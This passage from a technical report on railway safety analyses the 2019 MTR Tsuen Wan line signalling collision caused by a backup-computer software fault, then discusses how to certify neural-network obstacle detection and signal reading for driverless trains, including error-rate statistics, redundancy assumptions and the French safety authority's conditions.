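MTR's investigation panel, whose report appears in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's briefing paper *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), attributed three errors to the supplier. First, the supplier's development documents did not mention that the program no longer copied the conflict-zone data, so nobody planned a test or safety analysis of this change. Second, the programmers made the mistake in the routine. Third, they allowed C to take charge even when the conflict-zone data was missing.

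The third error made the second one dangerous, because every train would have stayed where it was if the program had not taken control without the data.

### Ten minutes on computer C

The panel's timeline, combined with EMSD's record of the trains, gives this sequence:

1. **About 2:34 am.** Staff switch off A, and B takes over. They then switch off B, and C takes over. As designed, this cancels all routes and stops all trains. Controllers begin to restart the trains one by one with a "Depart" command.
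2. **2:41:32.** A controller sends the command to train T112 at Central's platform 2. C sets a route for it over the crossover towards Admiralty, the next station.
3. **2:43:53.** Train T131 is waiting to enter Central. The controller cancels the fixed order of platforms, a routine adjustment that lets the computer send T131 to the empty platform 1.
4. **2:44:01.** C sets a route for T131 over the same crossover and clears it to proceed. Within moments, both trains are moving automatically.
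5. **About 2:44.** The driver of T131 sees the other train and presses the emergency stop, but too late. T131 hits T112 at 19 km/h while T112 is travelling at 31 km/h.

The collision damaged three cars of T112 and derailed the first car of T131. One driver grazed a knee. Trains between Central and Admiralty did not run for two days.

EMSD and its advisers later repeated the scenario on simulators in Hong Kong and at the supplier's development centre in Toronto, using the same version of the software. They also repeated it with the computers from the accident. The system again let both trains onto the crossover.

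### Why two backups gave no protection

A backup computer mainly improves availability, the share of time for which the railway can run trains, and common causes of failure limit even that benefit. Suppose each computer is out of action for one hour in 10,000, for unrelated reasons. A and B are then both out for one hour in 100 million, and all three computers for one hour in a trillion. If a fault in shared software or data also stops every computer for one hour in a million, a railway with two computers has neither working for about 1.01 hours in a million. Adding C reduces this to about 1.00 hours, an improvement of about 1%, and further computers of the same kind would achieve almost nothing.

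MTR's requirement covered shared data but not shared software. All three computers had the same hardware and program, and a plug determined whether each acted as A, B or C. The collision was not strictly a common-cause failure, since A and B were working until staff switched them off. The shared program contributed by making C look better tested than it was. According to MTR's panel, the supplier had already run many simulations of the common software and did not repeat them on C. But the faulty routine mattered only on C, and only after a switch, so tests on A and B could not expose it.

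The computers also did not check each other, as they would in a voting system. Whichever one was in charge decided alone.

The third computer, C, was not needed for safety. If a railway loses both A and B, it can keep its trains stopped while staff repair one of them. C was meant to shorten that wait, so its main effect on safety was to add a new way of leaving the safe state. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that advised EMSD, found that nobody had made clear why C was necessary or what benefit it would bring.

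### How backups multiply the states to test

Each added computer increases the number of possible configurations. A configuration specifies which computer is in charge, if any, and which others are available. Computers A and B have five configurations. Either one can be in charge with the other available or unavailable, which gives four, and in the fifth both are off. A third computer raises the total to 13, if a repaired computer can return as a standby.

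Testers must also check that each possible handover from one computer to another is safe, whatever the trains are doing at that moment. The last column below uses the 5,380 permitted states of the small junction described earlier.

| Computers | Configurations | Possible handovers | Handovers × track states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 10,760 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 32,280 |

C adds more states than this because it starts with incomplete data. If each of the six excluded kinds of data is either rebuilt or missing, C can start in 2⁶ = 64 conditions, only one of which is correct. Combined with the 5,380 track states, these conditions give 344,320 possible situations after a handover to C. A rule that C may not take charge until all six kinds of data are present would leave only the 5,380 situations with complete data to verify, along with the rule itself.

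Nobody tests every combination because there are so many, but that does not excuse the supplier, which only had to try one obvious case, two conflicting routes at a crossover after a switch to computer C. The supplier had tested the switch to C, but EMSD found that it had not fully tested conflicting routes afterwards, either in simulation or on the track. The international guidance for this type of system calls for as much simulation as possible before equipment leaves the factory.

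Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who advised EMSD, thought it difficult and perhaps impossible to discover everything complex software might do by testing it away from the railway. Smith considered simulations only as good as their designers' ideas about what could go wrong.

### The warnings before the collision

MTR's independent safety assessor, Arthur D Little, reported in October 2018 that weaknesses in the safety assurance process could lead to an unsafe event. In February and March 2019, it said it did not believe the system fully complied with recognised standards. Engineers had kept finding potential safety problems in the core software after it was certified, and the assessor considered the resulting risk of an unsafe event unacceptably high.

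In response, MTR postponed passenger service by six months, the fourth delay, but continued the night exercises. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was fit for passengers, not for testing. The assessor later told MTR's panel that it had found no specific reason to stop the tests.

The supplier's safety documents permitted the exercises, having placed no limit since October 2018 on the number of trains during a switch to C. Experts disagreed about how far MTR could rely on these documents. WSP, an engineering consultancy on MTR's panel, would also have allowed the exercise based on them. TPD System Asia found them unclear and impossible to trace to proper evidence, and concluded that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for authorisation. WSP's position would be reasonable if MTR had had no other information, but MTR's own assessor had repeatedly questioned the process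 that produced the documents.

Waiting might not have helped. The supplier planned to release a new software version in May 2019, but its list of corrections did not include this error. Extra checks that were mostly complete by 1 March had missed the error. An independent software audit planned for February was running late, and EMSD's advisers thought it might have missed the error too.

### Operator, government and supplier

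EMSD accepted the panel's explanation of the programming errors but criticised its report for ignoring the role of MTR's own project team. EMSD said publicly that the design was "unique and non-standard" and that MTR should "avoid over-reliance on the contractor". TPD System Asia added that MTR had not told the regulator about difficulties such as the assessor's latest findings.

Thales initially denied that its software design was at fault. According to the South China Morning Post's *MTR Corp embroiled in row with French software supplier Thales*, Amaury Jourdan, a Thales vice-president, linked the problem to the special "redundancy architecture" for Hong Kong. The lawmaker Michael Tien, citing insiders, told the newspaper that Thales also argued that MTR had never asked it to simulate this scenario.

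Jourdan was right about where the fault lay, but this does not absolve the supplier, which had written the software for that architecture. The fault's location also shows why a product's record elsewhere may be poor evidence about a modified version. Khaw (2019), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, told Singapore's parliament that 86 metros used the Thales product, each with software tailored to local needs. No line in Singapore had Hong Kong's second backup computer. Under the European rules described earlier, a company that used those metros as a reference system would have had to analyse that computer separately.

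### Seven years to return to the line

The government banned further train tests until MTR had completed the repairs and EMSD was satisfied. The panel's recommendations, which MTR and the supplier agreed to carry out, included these:

- The supplier would replace the software team responsible and hire an outside software assessor.
- The safety assessor would also certify the system for testing on the track.
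- MTR would improve its simulator in Hong Kong, because many scenarios could be simulated only in the supplier's overseas laboratory.
- A joint committee would oversee track tests.
- MTR would consider introducing the third computer in stages.

Tien wanted MTR to abandon the third computer. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong’s MTR Corp urged to abandon special backup*, Tien said managers had promised to consider this but worried that they would not get a refund.

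By April 2021, the repair had grown far beyond one routine. The supplier had a new team and was rewriting the requirements and tests function by function, which the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *提升鐵路綫信號系統的最新進展* (2021) describes as nearly as complex as redoing the entire software. That month, MTR Corporation's *Progress Update on Upgrading Signalling System for Railway Lines* (2021) reported that the corporation was building a new test platform at Tsing Yi station.

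Extensive track tests began in mid-2024, according to The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15*, and every train ran at least 200 km under the new system. The system entered passenger service on 15 March 2026, almost eight years after the original target of May 2018. RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026) reports that a few trains stopped slightly out of position on the first day, and that MTR could return to the old system if necessary. MTR plans to convert the other urban lines by 2029.

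### An error in ordinary software

The system that failed in Hong Kong had no learned component. Programmers wrote every instruction, and the rule that only one train may use a crossover at a time is among the oldest in signalling. The error came from three simple, reasonable decisions: to add a backup, to limit what it copied, and to use one program for all the computers. Together, they produced a condition that the written specification did not describe.

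Because the software was ordinary code rather than a learned component, engineers could reproduce the accident, find the routine that had not run and explain exactly why the trains had collided, but finding the error beforehand would have required somebody to look for it.

The error came to light before the system carried any passengers, which is one purpose of testing, but it did so through a collision with drivers on board. The exercise was meant to train staff, on the assumption that the software was already safe enough. Chance also played a part, since eight earlier exercises had passed without trouble and the original plan for the ninth used four trains instead of 34. MTR's panel concluded that two trains were enough for a collision, but that the larger number made the error more likely to appear.

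In passenger service, the error could have stayed hidden for decades. If A and B had both failed once every ten years, and one in ten of the resulting switches had led to conflicting routes at a crossover, the protection would have failed about once a century, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That is more than 100 times the limit for SIL 4.

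## Obstacle detection on driverless freight trains: measuring the error rate of a learned component

When a neural network overlooks a person on the track, engineers cannot trace the mistake to one faulty routine, as they could in Hong Kong. Some safety engineers therefore propose measuring how often the network makes mistakes and comparing that rate with a tolerable one. Jan Peleska of the University of Bremen, Anne Haxthausen of the Technical University of Denmark and several colleagues have worked through this approach for a driverless freight train.

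Driverless metros largely avoid the problem because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track. A freight train on an ordinary main line can meet a walker, a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing. The interlocking still keeps other trains out of its way, so the detection system only has to find objects that should not be there, but at GoA 4 it has to do so with no staff on board.

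### Confining the learned part

*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska) restricts learned software to perception, the step that turns camera images into a report such as "obstacle on this track" with an estimated distance. A conventional program, the kernel, decides how to respond. It uses the service brake if the obstacle is far away and the emergency brake if it is close.

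The kernel also chooses among four operating modes: normal autonomous running, autonomous running with reduced performance, remote control, and manual driving. Once a train switches to remote or manual control, it cannot return to autonomous running until somebody resets it. Engineers can write all these rules as a state machine before the train enters service, as they do for ETCS modes.

This division determines which parts the existing European standards can cover:

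| Part | Task | Basis for certification |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and brake interface | Decide when to brake and in which mode to run | Existing standards |
| Radio, balise reader, distance measurement | Supply the movement authority and the train's position | Existing standards |
| Cameras and voters | Supply images; compare the results of two channels | Existing standards |
| Learned perception | Recognise obstacles, lineside signals and landmarks | UL 4600 in addition |
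| Vehicle health supervision | Notice faults that a driver would hear or feel | Left out, because it is unclear what performance would suffice |

Learned perception is the exception because it has no written specification to check against, and the European standards contain no method for judging its training images, which may be incomplete or biased.

Some engineers read the standards as forbidding artificial intelligence above SIL 1. Jens Braband of the supplier Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the assessor TÜV Rheinland disagree in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They point out that the general standard, IEC 61508, advises against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above as a way of correcting faults during operation, because this would make a control system unpredictable. A network that does its normal job and never changes in service is a different case.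 Their reading fits the wording better, but it leaves the assessor without a method for assessing such a network.

### A trial evaluation against UL 4600

ANSI/UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. Its checklists concern road vehicles, but it is also meant for other products. Haxthausen and her co-authors applied it to their design in three steps, as a thought experiment without a real train, a trained network or a certification body.

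The researchers began with the hazards. A failure to detect an obstacle can cause a collision or a derailment, so the standard does not allow the function without some protection. For protection, they use two perception channels and a voter that selects the more cautious result. If the obstacle detection system fails, the train makes an emergency stop.

Next they described the conditions in which the train would run, which included day and night, tunnels, stations and all kinds of weather. Finally, they examined each stage between the sensor and the brakes. For the conventional stages, they found nothing that the European standards did not already cover. For the network, UL 4600 adds several demands:

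- The developers must list what the network has to distinguish, such as an obstacle on the train's own track and one on the next track, and must justify that the images cover the whole list.
- Errors must not cluster in one group. A system that watches train doors would fail if it had a good average but regularly overlooked people in wheelchairs.
- The network must be right for the right reason. It should recognise a child by size and face, for example, and not by the doll the child is carrying.
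- The training images must include events that are rare but would be severe, and none of them may appear in the test.

The researchers also advise against any learning in service, because they think it would be very hard to show that such learning could never make the train less safe.

Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains, metros and trams of this design could pass, but that high-speed trains could not, because published evidence of reliable obstacle detection stops at 120 km/h. They also rule out a train that relies on learned perception alone. Railways have far fewer images than the car industry, so estimates of a neural network's error rate are less trustworthy.

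This favourable result comes from the people who proposed the design, and it depends on judgement at the hardest points. The researchers consider it feasible to show that a test set is large and varied enough, but they did not have to assemble one. UL 4600 also sets no failure rate. Braband and Schäbe object that it specifies what a developer must argue but not how, and they quote the warning in its preface that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

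### Six channels and a voter

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) supply the missing numbers in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. The hazard is a false negative, in which the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. This reasoning holds for people on board, but not for someone on a level crossing. The rate still matches the European design target for failures that can kill at least one person but affect very few.

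The basic module has two channels with separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. The researchers would also accept two differently trained networks, a weaker condition than the one in the earlier evaluation.

Three such modules report to another voter, which brakes the train as soon as they disagree. The train therefore keeps running only if all six channels report a clear track.

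The risk assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree of everything that could lead one module to miss an obstacle.
2. Estimate by testing how often each channel misses one.
3. Test whether the two channels make their mistakes independently.
4. Calculate how often a whole module misses an obstacle.
5. Combine the three modules.

In the second step, the researchers group images by how the network responds to them. Two obstacle images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network keeps reporting an obstacle. Testers draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have at least one from every known class. If many images fit no class, the network has failed to recognise those obstacles, and the developers must retrain it and start again.

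This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. With 100 equally common classes, it takes about 519 draws on average to see every class. If one class accounts for only 1 image in 10,000, the average rises to at least 10,000. The researchers use this to calculate how many draws would almost certainly reveal a missing class of a given frequency.

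They prefer this method to counting errors, which would take about 10¹³ images to confirm an error probability of 10⁻¹². But the method cannot reduce that number by much. If the network misses a type of obstacle that appears in a share p of all images, testers discover this only when they draw such an image. The chance of drawing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, however well they know the other types. The method's main benefit is showing that the tests have exercised every way in which the network recognises an obstacle. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, develop the method further and defend it mainly on this ground.

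In the third step, an algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its result. A χ² test then checks whether the two channels' pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developers must retrain the network or change its structure.

The fourth step uses a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with a rate for each move between them. The model covers one cycle of the module, in which each channel takes an image, interprets it and passes on the result, and the voter compares the two results. Each stage can go wrong with some probability. A model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in an undetected miss, leaving the two channels' error probabilities as unknowns for engineers to fill in later. Faults in the cameras and the voter have very little effect on the result. The module's miss probability is almost exactly the product of the two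 channels' error probabilities.

### The result and what it assumes

If the train meets λ obstacles per hour and the channels miss each with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the hazard rate for the whole system is

λ × (p₁p₂)³.

The researchers assume two obstacles, or periods of degraded images, every 24 hours. They set both error probabilities at 0.04, since published results suggested that neither could yet be below 0.02. One module then misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles. Alone, it would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, far too high. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs, but this does not affect the final figure.) Three modules together give

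(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 290 times better than the target. The researchers conclude that the system could already meet SIL 3 with cameras alone, at speeds up to 120 km/h.

Nearly all of this safety comes from the assumption that the six channels fail independently. If each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the formula would still give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the target.

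But some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard, such as a person in dark clothes at dusk, and each channel misses 40% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each channel still misses 4% overall, and for any particular hard obstacle the channels' errors may be quite unrelated. The combined result is nevertheless very different:

| | Same chance of a miss for every obstacle | All misses among the hard tenth |
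|---|---|---|
| One channel misses | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both channels of a module miss | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| All six channels miss | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazard rate per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The hazard rate is 100,000 times higher and no longer reaches even SIL 1. The Cambrian signallers' check had the same weakness.

The pixel test might not detect failures that the two channels share. One channel may rely on the head and the other on the legs, yet both may fail because the whole figure is too dark. A statistical test that finds no relationship also doesn't prove that none exists. A more direct method would be to record which obstacles each channel misses and count how often the misses coincide. The researchers suggest adding radar or laser sensors to reduce the hazard rate further. These would probably help more than extra cameras, because darkness doesn't affect them as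 it does cameras.

The design also causes unnecessary braking, which the hazard rate does not measure. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so if each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, the train brakes unnecessarily about once every 167 hours, or once a week in continuous service.

Peleska and colleagues repeated the SIL 3 conclusion in December 2023, in a project led by Airbus that aims to use the same tests for aircraft. They still based it on assumptions and published error rates, not on measurements from a complete six-channel system.

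### What an error-free test proves

Any such measurement has to deal with the fact that a test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. Suppose a network misses an obstacle with probability p, and testers show it n independent obstacles. The chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does miss none, the testers can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

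(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 obstacles without a miss, the testers can therefore claim a miss probability below about 1 in 1,000. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if the network misses one obstacle and to about 6.3 if it misses two. Developers who see a miss will usually want to retrain the network. The count then returns to zero, because the retrained network is a different one.

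The same rule works for time. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, T hours without one show that the rate is below about 3/T per hour:

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One train running continuously | 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
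| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A large fleet could gather enough data to test against the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ within a few years, but only if somebody reliably notices every miss. Like a signal that wrongly shows green, a missed obstacle may leave no trace if it moves away before the train arrives.

### Images, encounters and hours

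Developers of neural networks usually report errors per image, while the railway's target is per hour. Between the two is the encounter, in which a train approaches one obstacle and either detects it in time or does not. The hourly rate is

obstacles met per hour × probability of missing one.

If a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours and its detector misses an obstacle with probability 10⁻³, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. With the two events a day that Gleirscher and colleagues assume, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 830 times higher. To meet the target on that railway, the detector could miss only about one obstacle in 830,000, and the 3/n rule would require 2.5 million error-free encounters instead of 3,000. An error rate can therefore support an integrity level only if we also know how often obstacles occur.

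At one obstacle per 10,000 hours, trains would take 30 million hours to meet 3,000 obstacles in normal running. Testing 3,000 encounters is therefore quicker than testing 30 million hours only if the encounters are staged, for example with dummies on a test track, and the results are valid only if the staged obstacles resemble the ones that trains will meet.

The error rate per image is even harder to interpret. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and an obstacle is in view for ten seconds before the train must brake, so the network has 100 images in which to detect it. If the network misses the obstacle in 10% of images at random, it will almost never miss it in all 100. But the error rate per image is also 10% if the network misses one obstacle in ten in every image and detects the others in every image, and in that case it fails in 10% of encounters.

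False alarms increase with the number of images. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 an hour. One false alarm per million images would stop the train about every 28 hours if each one triggered the brakes. A real system would probably brake only after detecting an obstacle in several images, but that would leave less time to brake for a real obstacle.

*Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov et al., 2026) develops methods for a related task, detecting that a train's wheels have run over something, as a driver might. Its neural network was right in 99.6% of cases on average, compared with 85% and 88.6% for two methods based on fixed thresholds. This is strong evidence that the network is the better method, but the same accuracy is compatible with very different hourly error rates. If the remaining 0.4% were all false alarms and the system made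 one decision a second, it would raise about 14 false alarms an hour. If the errors were all misses and the train ran over something once in 10,000 hours, the rate of missed events would be only 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### How a test can mislead

The 3/n rule requires independent tests, and consecutive images are far from independent. A team might record 300 encounters with 1,000 images each and find no errors in the 300,000 images. The rule then appears to give an error probability below 10⁻⁵. But if the images within an encounter are so alike that the network gets either all or none of them right, the team has in effect carried out only 300 tests, and the upper limit on the error probability is 1%.

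Real recordings are somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians use the formula

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of images, m is the number per encounter, and ρ measures how alike the results within an encounter are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 300,000 images are worth about 600 independent tests. The same applies to encounters if testers keep using one dummy on one stretch of track.

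The tests must also represent the conditions in service. Suppose a network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 in clear daylight but 1 in 20 on rainy nights, and a fifth of real encounters happen on rainy nights. In service, it will miss about 1% of obstacles. If the team tests it on 3,000 encounters in clear daylight, the network has a 74% chance of making no errors. The team would then claim a miss probability below 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. More tests in clear daylight would improve only the estimate for those conditions.

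Suitable data is scarce. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents a set of images recorded at a test centre in Görlitz to help developers build systems that detect people, identifies only a few other public datasets with labelled objects recorded by cameras on the front of real trains. Such sets help developers compare networks, but none is a random sample of what a freight train will meet over its working life.

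Copying or resampling existing images does not solve the problem. Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, warn that this mostly reproduces the original sample and only nominally enlarges it. They see more promise in recombining parts of recordings into new objects, or in simulation, provided the results contain new cases. Using a simulation also requires separate evidence that it resembles the railway.

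### Two routes within the existing standards

Braband and Schäbe nevertheless think the existing standards can accommodate learned components. They regard a network as a statistical model with very many parameters, and engineers already know how to assess calculations with a known probability of error. The risk analysis treats the component as a black box and assigns a SIL according to the consequences of failure, as for any other electronic function.

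The safety case then has two parts. The first covers the hardware and the program that runs the network. The program should be easy to develop to the required SIL because it only evaluates a fairly simple formula. The second covers the network's wrong decisions, which take up part of the tolerable functional failure rate and leave less for hardware faults.

A supplier can show that the network stays within its share in two ways, depending on the SIL. For a low SIL, it can use statistics. It freezes the trained network, then either tests it on a large, representative sample with known correct answers or runs it on trains without acting on its decisions. Braband and Schäbe require 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, corresponding to rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. They consider such totals hard to reach in practice, although in the later article they are more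 optimistic about cases where a supplier can collect data automatically.

For a higher SIL, they call for an analytical model, a mathematical description of how the data arises. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurements in each group follow a bell curve, and the system answers "right" if the measurement is above a threshold z. If the left group has mean m and spread σ, the probability of wrongly answering "right" is

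α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The engineers know m and σ only from a sample, so they use pessimistic values for both and add an allowance of 2γ in case the true values are worse still.

IEC 61508 allows a rarely needed SIL 1 function to fail in up to one use in ten. Braband and Schäbe split this 0.1 equally between the hardware and the algorithm, for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. The threshold must then be 1.96σ above the mean. At SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, the same split gives α = 0.000025 and a threshold about 4.06σ above the mean.

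Testing alone would need 120,000 error-free objects to confirm an error probability that low. The model needs far fewer because it uses a bell curve to predict how rare extreme measurements are. The result therefore depends on the accuracy of that prediction. If extreme measurements are more common than the bell curve predicts, a sample of a few hundred objects may not show it. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that engineers would have to justify the bell-curve assumption in practice.

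Nobody has a comparable model for camera images of obstacles, for the same reason that nobody can write a formal specification of them. Braband and Schäbe challenged researchers to build a safety argument for a network that separates two groups of points on a flat surface. They reasoned that if this proved impossible, at least some kinds of learned component could not be used for safety. Two years later, after students had worked on such problems in a competition, Braband and Schäbe still knew of no complete published safety argument for a learned component. Their alternative is to have a simple conventional system check every dangerous decision, so that where such a check exists, the network itself does not have to be proven safe.

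### Whether the standards must change

Working within the existing standards is practical because suppliers and assessors already know the procedures, and a new standard can take many years. One author works for a supplier and the other for an assessor, so both have some interest in this answer, but the argument does not depend on that.

Gleirscher and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, while their calculation multiplies the error probabilities of trained networks. Such errors are systematic, so the existing standards do not allow credit for the redundancy, but UL 4600 does. Peleska and colleagues therefore call the use of new standards "unavoidable", although only for perception.

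Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, add that some of the usual software checks are not meaningful for neural networks. The standards call for developers to trace each part of the code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual network parameter to one. They also call for a record of which code the tests have executed, because untested code in a conventional program may hide an unwanted function. A network runs much the same instructions for every image, so a single random image can cover most of the code without showing whether the network recognises people. The software standard EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence but does not explain when or how to use it. safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, likewise lists the lack of a railway safety standard for such perception systems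 among its main difficulties.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a network's mistakes are random. A frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image, so its errors are systematic in the standards' sense. The randomness comes from which images the train encounters. Braband and Schäbe note that an error found during validation will recur whenever the same data does, and ask whether a railway may run a system it knows is wrong in certain cases. They answer that it will probably have to tolerate some errors and count them in the hazard rate.

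Including systematic errors in the calculation is reasonable engineering, and it fits Short's doubts about the line between random and systematic failures. It also departs from EN 50126, which strengthens the case for extending the standards on this point. But Braband and Schäbe are right that a new standard would not by itself provide representative images or show that six channels fail independently.

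### How good the detector has to be

The choice of target may matter more than the choice of standard. According to Thomas and Conrad, published analyses of automated driving functions have arrived at levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The safe.trAIn project considers it acceptable for the system to fail in 1% of the cases where it is needed. By the 3/n rule, a team could support that claim by detecting all of 300 independent and representative obstacles, which is feasible in a test programme. On a railway with one obstacle per 10,000 train-hours, a 1% failure rate corresponds to 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour. With two obstacles a day, the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, far outside the SIL table.

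Another option is to require the system to perform at least as well as a human driver, but estimates of drivers' performance differ widely. Simple approaches use an assumed rate of one human error per 1,000 hours, which would be a demanding standard for a neural network. Thomas and Conrad cite a statistical study of accidents which found that drivers can prevent only about 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

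Drivers may still see the obstacles in the other 70% of cases. A heavy train needs a long distance to stop, so a driver may see a car on a crossing clearly and still hit it. A train with a perfect detector would hit it too. Before a railway can use drivers as the reference system, it needs to know how many of these collisions happened because the driver saw the obstacle too late, and how many nobody could have prevented.

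## Reading trackside signals: the French safety authority's conditions for learned models

On lines without cab signalling, drivers read coloured lamps beside the track to learn how far they may go. A driverless train on such a line needs a camera and a neural network to read the lamps. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (2022) that driverless metros avoid this task by using special communication equipment on the train and along the track. But autonomous trains are meant to run on existing tracks without modification.

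Boucault and colleagues work for EPSF, the French railway safety authority. In October 2023, EPSF published a fuller note on the conditions under which it could authorise systems containing learned models. EPSF calls the note "an initial collection of thoughts" and says it has no expertise in machine learning. No later version appears to have replaced the note. EPSF (2026) reports that in 2025 it tested whether artificial intelligence could interpret the European signalling specification, which is a different question from whether a train may rely on a learned model.

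### What the network has to read

French signals carry more information than road traffic lights. One type of panel can show up to 18 states, according to Harb, Rébéna and colleagues (2020), in *FRSign*, who published more than 100,000 labelled images of French signals. The number of lamps, their arrangement and whether they blink all matter:

| Lamps | Steady | Blinking |
|---|---|---|
| One yellow | Be ready to stop at the next signal | A less restrictive warning |
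| Two yellow, side by side | Slow down to 30 km/h | Slow down to 60 km/h |
| Two yellow, one above the other | Limit of 30 km/h | Limit of 60 km/h |
| One green | Proceed | Slow down to 160 km/h |

A network must compare images to detect blinking, but it can then mistake a steady lamp for a blinking one. Most of the panels recorded for FRSign use LEDs that flicker 100 times a second, too fast for a driver to notice, and if the camera's exposure is too short, some images show a lit lamp as dark. This mistake could make a train slow to 60 km/h instead of 30. Harb and colleagues avoided the problem with a longer exposure.

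The network also has to read signals early. A ten-car passenger train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop, so a yellow signal warns the driver that the next one is red. If the network mistakes yellow for green, the train may brake too late to stop at the red signal.

Obstacles are rare, which keeps down an obstacle detector's hourly failure rate, but a train passes signals constantly. Suppose it passes 40 an hour, and four of them require it to slow down or stop. If misreading one of those four could lead directly to a catastrophic collision, the European design target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows the learned model to misread only one such signal in four billion.

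Published results fall far short of the required level. For the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2025) trained three networks on cropped FRSign images, and they classified 85%, 90% and 92% of the test images correctly. Fel was studying methods of explanation, not aiming for the highest score, and a train would see each signal in many images. Still, in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) also found learned models far from the required level in their own railway example.

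### Models that act and models that advise

EPSF distinguishes between models that act directly in a safety function and models that advise a person. A model acts directly if nobody routinely checks its output before the train responds, even if a conventional program makes the final decision. EPSF's example is a model that reads signals for a driverless train. The note focuses on models that supply information to a conventional program, as in the freight train design described above, and leaves models that make the safety decision themselves for later study.

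An advisory model might look for cracks in rails and suggest repairs. Léo Andéol and co-authors propose using signal recognition in an advisory role too, to help drivers on secondary lines, where reading signals adds to their mental load.

Limiting a model to giving advice is less safe than it may seem, because people can check only what the model reports. An inspector can check a reported crack and find that it does not exist, but nobody knows to look for one the model missed. EPSF therefore assumes that a person cannot correct a missed warning. For warnings that do appear, it wants operators to have training, an independent way to check them, and reminders that the model can be wrong. A driver with a signal-reading aid is better placed than the rail inspector, because the driver can still see the signal through the windscreen. But the Cambrian incident suggests that some drivers will come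 to rely on the screen.

### Which errors matter

First, EPSF requires the applicant to demonstrate a level of accuracy for each output within a stated scope of use, which sets limits such as maximum speed, daylight and weather. An output counts as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be used.

Because correct code does not guarantee that the model will read a signal correctly, the applicant must justify the training as well as the code. Boucault and colleagues find a formal proof of accuracy hard to envisage at present, so they expect the evidence to be partly statistical.

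EPSF will not authorise a learned model by itself. It authorises a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, so what matters is how the model's errors change what the train does. EPSF illustrates this with a camera system that reports one of six things ahead: no obstacle, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. For a human, animal, tree or rock, the train makes an emergency brake application. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stopped train. These are some of the possible errors:

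| Actually ahead | Model reports | Train's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Tree | Brakes, as it should |
| Human | No obstacle | Continues |
| Human | Smoke | Accelerates towards the person |
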